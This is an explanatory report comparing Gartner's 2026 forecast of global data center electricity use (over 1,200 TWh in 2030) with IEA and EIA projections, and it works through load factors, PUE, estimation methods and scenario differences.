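# Gartner's 2026 data center electricity forecast compared with IEA and EIA projections

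## What do data center electricity forecasts measure?

Data centers are facilities that house servers, the computers that run websites, cloud services, business software and artificial intelligence (AI). A data center electricity forecast is an estimate of how much electricity these facilities will use in a future year, worldwide or in one country. For 2030, the research firm Gartner expects the world's data centers to use more than 1,200 terawatt-hours (TWh), while the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 950 TWh. The gap could reflect different expectations about AI. It could also arise because the two organizations count different equipment, or because one is predicting what will happen while the other is calculating what would follow from a set of assumptions.

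Gartner, which sells research and advice to business executives and technology suppliers, announced its worldwide forecast in a press release on June 10, 2026 (Gartner, 2026). The IEA, an intergovernmental organization with 32 member countries, analyzes global energy supply and demand and recommends policies to governments. Its current data center projection appears in Spencer and Singh's April 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*.

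The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. It covers the United States and serves governments, industry and other planners. By law, its analyses don't need any other official's approval. It published its long-range figures in April in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) also estimates US data center electricity use, with support from the Department of Energy, and the IEA has adopted its method to estimate use worldwide.

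### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. Forecasters usually give the power of data centers in gigawatts (GW) and their yearly energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so equipment that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 8.76 TWh. One TWh equals one billion kilowatt-hours, which the EIA abbreviates as BkWh.

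Data centers do not draw their full capacity all year, so converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires a load factor, which is the energy used in a year divided by what the stated capacity would use at full power. For example, a data center with 0.1 GW of equipment, including cooling, would use 876 GWh in a year at full power. If it uses 420 GWh, its load factor is 48%. If computing equipment accounts for 350 of those 420 GWh, the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE), or total energy divided by computing energy, is 1.2. Every kilowatt-hour of computing then requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling and other support. For the world in 2025, Spencer and Singh estimate an average load factor of 48%, which they call the capacity factor, and an average PUE of 1.38.

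Load factors are low partly because servers spend much of their time waiting for work, and they draw power while they wait. In *Energy and AI* (2025), its first special report on the subject, the IEA estimated that a modern server at rest draws around 35% of its rated power. Average utilization, the share of available computing that is in use, was below 20% in smaller company-run data centers and up to 50% in the largest ones. The agency's model combines these quantities as follows:

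average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

If power draw rises linearly with utilization, a server that draws 350 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at full utilization would average 480 watts at 20% utilization and 675 watts at 50%.

The word "capacity" has several meanings too. Spencer and Singh estimate that installed capacity worldwide in 2025 was 82 GW for computing equipment alone, or 114 GW with cooling and other support equipment. Maximum designed capacity is what a building could support if it were full of servers, and many are not. Interconnection capacity is the maximum power that an operator asks the grid to be able to supply, and it includes a further margin. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab's latest estimate, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that US data centers use about 50% of their interconnection capacity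 on average, but caution that the evidence for this is thin. The IEA gives the same percentage for installed capacity in the United States. Because interconnection capacity normally exceeds installed capacity, the two percentages are hard to reconcile, and conversions that use either are approximate.

### What uses electricity in a data center

Servers account for about 60% of electricity demand in modern data centers, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage systems use about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling's share ranges from about 7% in efficient hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities of companies such as Amazon and Google, to over 30% in less efficient enterprise data centers, which businesses and institutions run for themselves. Backup power equipment, lighting and offices use most of the rest. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total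 electricity use divided by the amount its IT equipment uses, therefore ranges from just under 1.15 in hyperscale facilities to around 2 in enterprise ones.

The EIA reports server electricity use separately, whereas Gartner and the IEA include cooling in their totals. If servers use 60% of a data center's electricity, figures of 60 TWh for servers and 100 TWh for whole data centers can both be correct for the same buildings.

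Much of the expected growth comes from servers with accelerators. These are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs), that do many calculations in parallel, which is necessary for training and running AI models. Each new generation has tended to draw more power, and designers also pack more chips together so that they can exchange data quickly and work as a single computer. Spencer and Singh compare two Nvidia designs. In the 2020 Ampere design, each chip drew around 400 watts, and a rack (a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator) held 32 chips and drew around 13 kilowatts. In the later Blackwell design, each chip draws 1,000 watts, and a rack holds 72 chips and draws 130 kilowatts. Newer chips do more calculations per unit of electricity, but total consumption still rises when demand for computing grows faster than efficiency.

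AI's share of data center electricity is harder to measure because operators often cannot see what their customers' machines are doing. Analysts commonly use the consumption of servers with accelerators as a proxy, which the IEA put at 15% of data center electricity in 2024. This proxy misses some AI that runs on conventional servers and includes some accelerators used for other scientific work. Published AI figures also differ in scope. Gartner's category of AI-optimized servers excludes cooling, while the IEA's category of AI-focused data centers covers whole facilities, including cooling.

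### Where estimates draw the boundary

Forecasters have to decide what counts as a data center. Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency mining, although it also fills buildings with computers that use a lot of electricity. The IEA left out machines dedicated to blockchain processing when it described types of computing infrastructure in 2025, which suggests but does not confirm that its totals also omit them. News coverage often does not separate cryptocurrency mining from other data centers. *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027* (Disavino, 2026), a Reuters report on the EIA's outlook, names data centers for AI and for cryptocurrency together as a cause of rising demand.

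Small server rooms in offices are another borderline case. The EIA counts servers across commercial building types and places standalone data centers under "other buildings." A count based on server sales can also include the servers in these rooms. The list of planned projects that Spencer and Singh use covers only hyperscale and colocation facilities, so it would not include a company's own server room.

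The IEA counts telecommunications equipment only if it is inside a data center. It includes the switches and routers that connect servers and excludes equipment that carries data to users, such as 5G towers.

Estimates based on utility sales can miss electricity that data centers generate on site, because it may not pass through a utility's meter. Estimates that multiply the amount of equipment by its power draw include this electricity. Spencer and Singh think 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation could be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

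Gartner divides its total into conventional servers, AI-optimized servers, and "cooling and other infrastructure." Its announcement does not specify how Gartner treats any of these borderline cases, or which category includes storage and networking equipment.

### Why no metered world total exists

Every historical total for the world's data center electricity use is a modeled estimate, the IEA explained in 2025, because very few governments require operators to publish comprehensive figures. Most companies in the sector do not report their data centers' consumption separately. Detailed data on installed capacity exist, but mainly in expensive commercial databases with inconsistent definitions. The gaps are substantial in China, which accounts for around a quarter of world consumption by the IEA's estimate.

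Company disclosures cover only part of the total. Spencer and Singh put the combined electricity use of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta at about 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% from 2023. That is roughly a quarter of the IEA's 2024 estimate for data centers worldwide. The sum is partly inferred, because the IEA derived Amazon's electricity use from figures on its water demand. Disclosures also arrive late. In April 2026, the most recent full year available was 2024.

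Forecasters can therefore disagree even about past years. For 2025, Gartner's figure is 447 TWh and the IEA's is 485 TWh. The IEA acknowledged in 2025 that estimates of past consumption vary widely, but it found that studies combining several sources of data broadly agreed with its own estimates. This gives some support to the IEA's starting point, though its projection for 2030 could still be wrong.

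### Four ways to estimate electricity use

A shipment-based model starts with the number of servers that manufacturers sell. Smith and colleagues use shipments and average lifetimes to calculate how many servers are operating in a given year. They multiply that number by the average power draw per server, add the power used by storage and networking equipment, and then multiply the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to account for cooling and other overhead.

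As a simplified example, if manufacturers ship one million servers a year and each lasts five years, five million are in operation. At an average of 500 watts each, they draw 2.5 GW, or 21.9 TWh over a year. With a PUE of 1.4, the data centers use 30.7 TWh.

The IEA follows the same approach, which is attractive because analysts can track sales of physical goods like servers, though only indirectly. Market research firms such as IDC and Omdia supply the shipment figures, and Smith and colleagues describe how analysts estimate accelerator revenue and convert it to a number of chips using modeled average prices. Orders typically extend six months to two years ahead, so the figures for 2030 depend heavily on judgment about future demand.

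Other estimates start from construction pipelines, which are lists of data centers that developers are building or have announced. Satellite images can confirm that work has begun, so the evidence is fairly strong for projects close to completion but much weaker for announcements. Spencer and Singh calculate that completing every project planned at the beginning of 2026 would at least double the world's installed capacity, but they do not expect that to happen. Operators also fill new buildings gradually, so multiplying announced capacity by 8.76 will overstate consumption even for projects that go ahead.

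Utilities and grid operators can also draw on requests for new connections, though the power requested can greatly exceed what customers will eventually use. At the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's grid operator, requests from large electricity users, mainly data centers, rose from about 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The grid's record demand is 85 GW. Spencer and Singh note that some requests may be speculative and that many will not lead to construction. Requests do show where developers want power, so they are more useful for a utility's local planning than for estimating a national total.

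The EIA uses its National Energy Modeling System, which represents the whole energy system, including fuel supply, power generation and energy use by sector, along with their effects on prices and the economy. The model includes data center servers as one use of electricity in commercial buildings, and growth in commercial floor space affects demand for them. The EIA can therefore examine which power plants would meet additional demand and at what cost, which it could not do from a count of servers alone. Its data center projections still depend on its assumptions about the number of servers and their power draw.

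### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen. A projection is a calculation of what would happen under stated assumptions, which need not be the most likely ones. A set of these assumptions is a scenario, which energy agencies often call a case. Modelers usually publish several scenarios to show how much the outcome depends on things they cannot know.

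Gartner calls its figures a forecast and gives a single number for each year. The IEA publishes four cases, with the Base Case as its central projection. The Lift-Off Case assumes stronger AI adoption and fewer obstacles to construction, while the other two explore greater efficiency and slower growth, respectively. The IEA uses several cases because industry forecasts of chip and server shipments extend only three to five years, and power plants and grids can take longer to plan and build. The Base Case is the most natural one to compare with Gartner's forecast, although the IEA attaches more conditions to it.

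The EIA publishes its forecasts and projections separately. Its monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecasts about two years ahead. In July 2026, as Disavino reported, it forecast that total US electricity use would rise from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to 4,399 TWh in 2027. The *Annual Energy Outlook* contains projections to 2050, most of them under the laws and regulations in force in December 2025. Readers often took its baseline, then called the Reference case, for the agency's view of the most likely future. In 2026 the EIA renamed it the Counterfactual Baseline without changing how it constructs the case, and the agency now tells readers not to regard it as the most likely of its cases.

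## What did Gartner forecast, and how do its gigawatts relate to its terawatt-hours?

Gartner expects data centers worldwide to use 565 TWh of electricity in 2026 and 702 TWh in 2027. The table shows its figures in TWh, with growth over the previous year in parentheses.

| Year | Conventional servers | AI-optimized servers | Cooling and other infrastructure | All data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
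| 2025 | 193 (0.9%) | 95 (83.6%) | 159 (10.5%) | 447 (15.5%) |
| 2026 | 195 (1.2%) | 175 (84.2%) | 195 (22.6%) | 565 (26.4%) |
| 2027 | 200 (2.4%) | 258 (47.8%) | 243 (24.6%) | 702 (24.1%) |

The 2027 categories add up to 701 because of rounding.

Gartner's estimate for 2024, which is not in the table, can be calculated from the growth rates for 2025. *More Power To You* (Prickett Morgan, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Platform, puts the total at 387 TWh. The same calculation for each category gives about 191 TWh for conventional servers, 52 TWh for AI-optimized servers and 144 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure.

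Gartner expects AI-optimized servers to account for most of the growth in consumption between 2025 and 2027, adding 163 TWh out of a total increase of 255 TWh. Cooling and other infrastructure adds 84 TWh and conventional servers only 7 TWh. AI-optimized servers add slightly more in 2027 (83 TWh) than in 2026 (80 TWh), but their growth rate falls from 84% to 48% because the starting amount is larger.

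### Growth to 2030

For 2030, Gartner gives a total of "over 1,200TWh" and no breakdown. If the figure is exactly 1,200 TWh, the average annual growth from 2025 is:

(1,200 ÷ 447)^(1/5) − 1 = 21.8%

Prickett Morgan's figure is 20.8% because it is calculated from 2024 and so includes the slower growth of 2025. Percentage growth slows from 26% in 2026 to 24% in 2027 and 19.6% a year over the following three years. The amount added each year increases, from 118 TWh in 2026 to 137 TWh in 2027 and an average of 166 TWh a year from 2028 to 2030. All the growth rates to 2030 are minimums because Gartner's figure is "over" 1,200 TWh.

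Gartner also forecasts what it calls power demand, which rises from 104 GW in 2025 to 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. The average increase from 2025 to 2030 is 22.8% a year, slightly faster than the growth in energy use.

### What AI servers overtake in 2027

Gartner forecasts that AI-optimized servers will use more electricity than conventional servers for the first time in 2027, at 258 TWh against 200 TWh. Some news coverage made a much larger claim. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) adds the word "combined," which suggests that AI servers will use more electricity than everything else in a data center.

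On Gartner's figures, AI-optimized servers will not overtake all other data center equipment in 2027. They will account for 37% of electricity consumption that year, while everything else will use 444 TWh, or 72% more than they do. Tom's Hardware itself reports that their share will be "close to half" by 2030, which would still not put them ahead. The text of its article also makes the correct comparison, which is with conventional servers.

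TechRadar's *‘The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins’* (2026), which credits Tom's Hardware, applies Gartner's comparison of AI and conventional servers to whole data centers. It gives 258 TWh as the consumption of AI data centers and says they will overtake conventional ones in 2027. But Gartner's 258 TWh excludes cooling, and many AI servers may share a building with conventional ones.

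Gartner's public figures are not enough to determine whether AI servers and their cooling will together use more than half of all data center electricity in 2027. Half of the 2027 total is 351 TWh, so AI-optimized servers would need to account for at least 93 of the 243 TWh that Gartner assigns to cooling and other infrastructure, or 0.36 kWh for every kilowatt-hour the servers use. If all servers needed the same amount of supporting electricity per kilowatt-hour, AI-optimized servers and their support would use about 395 TWh, which is 44 TWh more than half. If most AI servers were in the most efficient hyperscale facilities, where cooling and other overhead can take less than 0.15 kWh per kilowatt-hour of computing, their share could be less than half.

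Gartner attributes 31% of data center electricity in 2026 to AI-optimized servers, a figure that news reports often repeat. This figure also counts only the electricity the servers themselves use, not their cooling. Assigning the electricity for cooling and other infrastructure to servers in proportion to their use would raise AI's share to 47%.

### Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Gartner's 132 GW and 565 TWh for 2026 describe the same data centers. The two figures are related as follows:

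1. Drawing 132 GW for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 132 × 8.76 = 1,156 TWh.
2. Gartner expects data centers to use 565 TWh.
3. The implied load factor is 565 ÷ 1,156, or 49%.

Conversely, using 565 TWh in a year requires an average power of 565 ÷ 8.76 = 64 GW, slightly less than half of 132 GW. The table shows this calculation for each year for which Gartner published both quantities.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
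|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand (GW) | 104 | 132 | 290 |
| Energy at full power all year (TWh) | 911 | 1,156 | 2,540 |
| Forecast energy use (TWh) | 447 | 565 | over 1,200 |
| Implied load factor | 49% | 49% | at least 47% |
| Average power (GW) | 51 | 64 | at least 137 |

The lower load factor for 2030 is probably not meaningful. Consumption of about 1,245 TWh would give 49% again, and Gartner could have described that as "over 1,200 TWh".

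Multiplying 290 GW by 8.76 without applying a load factor gives 2,540 TWh for 2030, more than twice what Gartner forecasts. Each percentage point of load factor adds about 25 TWh, so a load factor of 40% would give 1,016 TWh and one of 60% would give 1,524 TWh. The difference of roughly 250 TWh between Gartner and the IEA in 2030 is equivalent to only ten percentage points. A capacity forecast is therefore a weak basis for forecasting energy use unless the forecaster also knows how intensively operators will use their equipment.

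Smith and colleagues convert in the opposite direction, from energy to power. They estimate that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. They assume that data centers use 50% of their interconnection capacity, and conclude that the country will need 148 GW of interconnection capacity. Applying the same assumption to Gartner's energy figures gives 102 GW for 2025, 129 GW for 2026 and at least 274 GW for 2030, all fairly close to Gartner's published power figures.

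The similarity is weak evidence that 50% is correct, because Gartner may have relied on a similar rule of thumb. Gartner's load factor is almost identical in 2025 and 2026. This could be because Gartner calculated its gigawatts from its terawatt-hours, or vice versa, or because it modeled them separately and found that operators' habits changed little in a year.

Data centers' energy use can change while their capacity stays the same. In Smith and colleagues' High Inference Energy scenario, the servers that run finished AI models are busier and draw more power when idle. US consumption in 2030 is 782 TWh instead of 649 TWh, but operators install the same equipment and need the same 148 GW of connections. The share of that capacity in use rises from 50% to about 60%.

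### Why capacity exceeds average use

Part of the unused capacity is deliberate. Data center operators promise customers nearly uninterrupted service, so they install more electrical equipment than they need on an ordinary day. For example, an operator might install two power systems, each able to support all the servers if the other fails. When both are working, each carries half of what it could. Operators also need spare equipment to shut down part of a system for maintenance. Smith and colleagues give redundancy and maintenance as the reasons for their estimate of 50%.

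Servers rarely draw their full rated power, but designers must plan for it because a building that could not supply it might fail when demand was highest. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers draw 20% of their rated power when idle, and that in 2030 they run at 80% utilization when training models but only 20% when answering users' requests. If power rises linearly from idle to the rated maximum, a server used for training averages 84% of its rated power and one that answers requests averages 36%. AI data centers may therefore have quite different load factors depending on how customers use them.

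New buildings also take time to fill. If a data center's consumption rises steadily from zero to 100 megawatts (MW) over two years, it averages 25 MW in the first year and 75 MW in the second, although its capacity is 100 MW throughout. New buildings make up a larger share of capacity when the industry grows quickly. In Gartner's forecast, the 28 GW added in 2026 is 21% of that year's capacity. Rapid construction therefore tends to keep the average load factor down, even if older facilities are nearly full.

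Finally, operators often request larger grid connections than they turn out to need. They may want room to expand, and obtaining a second connection later could take years. Utilities and grid operators allow for this when they forecast demand. In a webinar on the subject, Berkeley Lab (2026) listed four adjustments that they can make to the power that customers request:

- The delay factor is the average number of months by which projects run late.
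- The probability factor is the likelihood that a project will come online at all.
- The utilization rate is the ratio of actual to requested peak demand.
- The ramp rate is the time that projects are expected to take to reach their full requested capacity.

This utilization rate compares two peaks, whereas a load factor compares average use with capacity. Suppose an operator requests 100 MW, draws 70 MW at the busiest moment of the year and averages 56 MW. Its utilization rate is 70%. Its average draw is 80% of its peak and 56% of the power it requested. Analysts sometimes call each of these three percentages "utilization". The word can also mean the share of a server's computing ability that is in use, as in the training figures above.

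Neither these ratios nor Gartner's 290 GW forecast shows how much generating capacity the world must build for data centers by 2030. Smith and colleagues point out that the generating capacity needed for new users does not necessarily equal the interconnection capacity they request, and that some data centers may build their own power supply and do without a grid connection. The ratios could also change, since the industry is trying to use its connections more fully by designing better power systems and managing when its equipment draws power.

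### What Gartner means by "power demand"

Power demand usually means the power customers are drawing at a particular time. Gartner cannot mean average demand, which would be 64 GW in 2026 according to its own energy figures. It probably doesn't mean peak demand either, because the world's data centers would then have to draw twice as much power at their busiest moment as they do on average. That is unlikely, since servers draw power even when idle and data centers in different time zones are busy at different hours.

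The gigawatt figures more plausibly measure capacity. In the Australian edition of its announcement, Gartner (2026) refers clients to a paid report, *Forecast: Data Centre Power Capacity and Consumption, Worldwide, 2024-2030, 1Q26*. The public announcement has one series in gigawatts, which is probably the capacity in that title, and one in terawatt-hours, which is probably the consumption. Prickett Morgan similarly reads the forecast as covering both the power that data centers consume and the power allocated to them.

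Gartner's gigawatt figure must include some capacity that is already operating. The figure for 2025 was 104 GW, and data centers could not have used 447 TWh that year without at least 51 GW in operation. Tom's Hardware describes the gigawatt figure as "peak capacity that has yet to be built, permitted, and connected," but that description fits, at most, the capacity that operators have yet to add.

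It is less clear which kind of capacity Gartner is counting, because its ratio of 49% could be for either of two kinds. It is close to the IEA's 2025 load factor of 48% for installed capacity, including cooling, and to the 50% that Smith and colleagues assume for interconnection capacity.

Gartner's 104 GW is less likely to cover computing equipment alone. If the world's average PUE was 1.38 in 2025, as the IEA estimates, computing equipment used about 324 of Gartner's 447 TWh. With 104 GW of computing equipment, the load factor would be only 36%, compared with 49% for computing equipment in the IEA's figures.

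The load factor also depends on whether 132 GW is the average for 2026 or the level at the end of the year, which Gartner does not specify. If it is the year-end level and capacity rises steadily from 104 GW, the average for the year would be 118 GW and the load factor would be 55%. The 49% figure is best used to convert between Gartner's own numbers, and may not describe how fully operators use their data centers.

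Gartner has used "electricity demand" for both gigawatts and terawatt-hours. The headline of the US edition of its June 2026 announcement reports 26% growth in electricity consumption, measured in terawatt-hours, while the Australian edition's headline reports 27% growth in electricity demand, measured in gigawatts. In its previous forecast, Gartner (2025) used "electricity demand" for terawatt-hours. Readers who compare growth rates from different Gartner announcements need to check the units, even when the wording is the same.

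### Cooling and other infrastructure

Gartner's three categories seem to offer a simple way to estimate PUE, by dividing total data center electricity use by server use. In 2025, data centers used 447 TWh in total, and conventional and AI-optimized servers together used 288 TWh, which gives 1.55. The ratio is 1.53 for both 2026 and 2027.

These ratios are well above the IEA's average PUE of 1.38 for 2025, but the comparison is misleading. Smith and colleagues define the computing equipment in a PUE calculation as including storage and networking as well as servers. Gartner has no category for either. If Gartner includes them in "cooling and other infrastructure," dividing by server use alone makes data centers look less efficient than they are.

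The size of the difference supports this explanation. With a PUE of 1.38, all computing equipment would have used 324 TWh in 2025, leaving about 123 TWh for cooling, power equipment and other overhead. Servers used 288 TWh of the 324, so storage and networking would have used 36 TWh, or 8% of total data center electricity use. The IEA's estimates for the two add up to as much as 10%, so 8% is reasonable. Gartner's figures are consistent with the IEA's view of efficiency if "other infrastructure" includes storage and networking.

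The category's growth also suggests that it contains more than cooling. Gartner expects electricity use to rise by 170 TWh for servers and 84 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure between 2025 and 2027. The second increase equals 0.49 kWh for every extra kilowatt-hour of server use, more than three times the overhead of the most efficient hyperscale facilities. Either Gartner expects many new servers to go into less efficient buildings, or a good part of the increase comes from networking and storage. Tom's Hardware attributes the category's entire 195 TWh in 2026 to cooling systems, but Gartner's label also includes other infrastructure.

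### What Gartner has not published

In its public announcement, Gartner does not say whether its analysts began with server shipments, construction plans or something else, or what they assumed about each server's power draw and lifetime. Gartner also does not define "AI-optimized server" there, so it is unclear whether the category includes servers that are configured for AI but have no accelerators. Smith and colleagues count those separately from ordinary servers because their extra memory and networking use more energy.

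Gartner gives no regional figures in its worldwide announcement, though it evidently has some. *AI drives data centre power demand surge in Australia* (Tarre, 2026) reports Gartner forecasts for Australia of 1.1 GW in 2025, almost 1.5 GW in 2026 and almost 3.8 GW in 2030. Tom's Hardware puts US consumption at about 204 TWh in 2026, or 36% of the world total, with about 68 TWh of it in AI data centers. The article does not give a source for these US figures, which may come from material Gartner gave to journalists or clients. The US total looks low, since Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers had already used 192 TWh in 2024.

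The 2030 forecast has no breakdown by type of equipment. Gartner's previous forecast had AI-optimized servers using 44% of the 2030 total. The same share of 1,200 TWh would be about 530 TWh. Tom's Hardware reports a share "close to half", which would be nearly 600 TWh. The difference matters for any comparison with the IEA, because AI equipment is the part of the forecast that depends most on judgment.

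Gartner's forecast has no uncertainty range. For the United States in 2030, Smith and colleagues give a range from 20% below their central estimate to 30% above it, calculated by setting all their uncertain assumptions low or high at once. The same percentages would put Gartner's forecast between about 960 and 1,560 TWh. Gartner's actual uncertainty could be smaller or larger, but readers can't judge it from a single number.

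It is also unclear whether the forecast accounts for limits on power supply. Gartner warns that the grid will not meet the needs of future data center construction. The 1,200 TWh could be what data centers would use with enough electricity, or what they will use despite the shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, the forecast allows for equipment shortages, delayed and canceled projects, and geopolitical disruption, including conflict involving Iran. If so, 1,200 TWh is closer to a prediction of actual use, but the public announcement does not mention these allowances.

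The paid report may answer many of these questions. The "1Q26" in its title suggests Gartner prepared the forecast in the first quarter of 2026, a few months before announcing it. As of early December 2026, the June figures appear to be Gartner's latest public global forecast. Its analysts are due to discuss data center power again at a conference in Las Vegas on December 8–10.

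## What does the IEA project, and why is its 2030 figure lower than Gartner's?

The IEA projects that the world's data centers will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. This is the Base Case in Spencer and Singh's April 2026 report, whose data tables list the 2030 figure as 945 TWh. Growth averages 14.3% a year, compared with at least 21.8% in Gartner's forecast. In 2025, data center consumption grew by 17% while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's press release for the report, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

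The IEA projects that AI-focused data centers will account for about two-thirds of the increase in data center electricity use to 2030. Their consumption grew by 50% in 2025, to roughly 150 TWh, and the IEA expects it to more than triple to about 465 TWh in 2030. It expects other data centers' consumption to rise from about 335 TWh to 480 TWh over the same period. AI-focused facilities would then use almost half of all data center electricity, up from 31% in 2025.

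The United States and China together account for nearly 80% of the growth. China's consumption rises from 117 TWh to 277 TWh, and Europe's from 72 TWh to 114 TWh. Without a regional breakdown from Gartner, we cannot tell which countries the two organizations disagree about.

The IEA expects data centers to account for around 3% of world electricity demand in 2030. The share would be nearly 4% under Gartner's forecast.

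### How the IEA calculates electricity use

The IEA runs its shipment-based model separately for each region and for three types of data center: hyperscale facilities, enterprise facilities, and colocation and service provider facilities, which rent out space or computing.

The table shows worldwide Base Case results for 2030, with 2025 for comparison. Electricity use is in TWh, and small differences are due to rounding.

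| Type of data center | Computing equipment, 2030 | PUE, 2030 | Total, 2030 | Total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 342 | 1.10 | 378 | 200 |
| Colocation and service provider | 266 | 1.33 | 355 | 170 |
| Enterprise | 124 | 1.71 | 213 | 115 |
| All | 732 | 1.29 | 945 | 485 |

For server shipments, the modelers use IDC's figures for 2019 to 2028 and compare them with data from Omdia, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and the Borderstep Institute. The shipments for 2029 and 2030 must therefore come from other sources or from the IEA's own judgment. Spencer and Singh also list Gartner publications from 2014 to 2020 among their sources, so the IEA's and Gartner's estimates of past consumption may not be entirely independent.

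The IEA takes server lifetimes, power draw and utilization from Berkeley Lab's US estimates and applies them worldwide. This would make its totals less accurate if servers in other countries last longer or spend more time idle. The IEA does adjust PUE for regional climate, because cooling takes more electricity in hot places.

The most important assumption for AI is how many accelerators manufacturers ship. In the Base Case, annual shipments in 2030 are 2.2 times those of 2025, in line with Omdia's projections. By then, operators are adding about 20 GW of servers with accelerators each year, excluding cooling and conventional servers.

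Electricity use can triple when annual shipments only double, because new chips add to those already running. Suppose manufacturers ship 100 accelerators in 2025 after several years of 50% annual growth, and each one lasts five years and draws the same power. About 260 would be in operation in 2025. If shipments then grow by 17% a year, they reach 220 in 2030, and about 820 accelerators are in operation, 3.2 times as many as in 2025. The real calculation also depends on changes in power draw, utilization and lifetime.

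### The IEA's four cases

The table shows the IEA's four cases. Spencer and Singh describe the 2035 figures as exploratory because growth that far ahead is so uncertain.

| Case | Installed capacity, 2030 (GW) | Electricity use, 2030 (TWh) | Electricity use, 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 241 | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| Base | 226 | 945 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 205 | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 200 | 833 | 942 |

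In the Headwinds Case, companies have trouble making money from AI and invest less, while local constraints and electricity supply problems delay construction. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, but operators meet it with less electricity, for example by using smaller AI models where they are good enough.

The data tables suggest that much of the saving in the High Efficiency Case comes from moving work out of enterprise data centers. These use 107 TWh in 2030, half as much as in the Base Case. Hyperscale and colocation facilities use slightly more than in the Base Case.

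Gartner's forecast of over 1,200 TWh in 2030 is higher than all four IEA cases. It is at least 19% above the Lift-Off Case, which would reach 1,200 TWh in about 2032 if it grew at a steady rate between 2030 and 2035. The Base Case is still slightly below 1,200 TWh in 2035.

Gartner's forecast is much closer to an older version of the Lift-Off Case. In that case in the IEA's 2025 report, consumption triples between 2024 and 2030, which would take it to about 1,250 TWh. Spencer and Singh moved the case closer to the Base Case because of physical constraints on construction and local concerns about data centers. Gartner's forecast therefore appears to match the IEA's high case when compared with the 2025 report, but it is outside the range of the 2026 update.

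The low end of the range has also moved. In the IEA's 2025 report, consumption in the Headwinds Case leveled off at around 700 TWh. Spencer and Singh describe the case as largely unchanged since then, but their figure for 2035 is 942 TWh. The 2035 figure in the High Efficiency Case changed much less, from around 970 TWh to 1,013 TWh.

The IEA's highest and lowest cases for 2030 differ by only 175 TWh. The IEA attaches no probabilities to its cases, so they don't necessarily span the full range of likely outcomes. Applying the percentages from Smith and colleagues' US uncertainty range to the Base Case would give roughly 760 to 1,230 TWh, which includes Gartner's forecast of 1,200 TWh. Gartner's forecast is outside the IEA's published cases but may be within the uncertainty of the IEA's method.

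### The World Energy Outlook 2026

The IEA may have raised its central figure slightly since April. It published its main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, on November 19. In *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, published on TechCentral.ie, Kitson (2026) reports that the agency now expects data centers to consume a total of about 1,000 TWh, apparently in 2030. The Euronews headline *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) is less specific, but doubling the 2025 figure of 485 TWh would give 970 TWh.

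The IEA may have raised its projection by about 50 TWh since April, or these reports may be rounding the same projection. Even at 1,000 TWh, the IEA's figure would be at least 200 TWh below Gartner's.

The new figure may also belong to a different kind of scenario. As Evans (2026) explains in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief, the outlook's main scenarios differ in their assumptions about government policy:

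- The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already passed into law or put into force.
- The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force.
- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario works backward from a limit of 1.5°C on global warming in 2100.

The four data center cases differ instead in AI adoption, efficiency and obstacles to construction, so a figure from the outlook does not necessarily update the Base Case. Evans also reports that the main scenarios changed little from the previous year's, despite the energy crisis that followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. This makes a large revision for data centers less likely but does not rule one out, because data centers use only a small share of the world's energy.

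When Gartner announced its forecast on June 10, the IEA's current figure was 950 TWh. The next day, the IEA's Natalie Kauf presented Spencer and Singh's report at the Asia Clean Energy Forum. The comparisons below use the April figures, which have detailed data tables and date from about the same time as Gartner's.

### Comparing the two year by year

The IEA's data tables have no figures between 2025 and 2030, and Gartner's announcement has none for 2028 and 2029. In the table, an asterisk marks an interpolation, which assumes the same percentage growth every year between two published figures. Gartner's 2024 figure is the one calculated earlier from its 2025 growth rate.

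| Year | Gartner (TWh) | IEA Base Case (TWh) | Gartner minus IEA (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 387 | 416 | −29 |
| 2025 | 447 | 485 | −38 |
| 2026 | 565 | 554* | 11 |
| 2027 | 702 | 633* | 69 |
| 2028 | 839* | 724* | 115 |
| 2029 | 1,004* | 827* | 177 |
| 2030 | over 1,200 | 945 | at least 255 |

Gartner's figure is 38 TWh lower than the IEA's in 2025, almost the same in 2026 and at least 255 TWh higher in 2030. The year in which it overtakes the IEA's depends on how the IEA's figures are interpolated. If the IEA's figure rose by the same amount every year, it would be 577 TWh in 2026, slightly above Gartner's, and 669 TWh in 2027.

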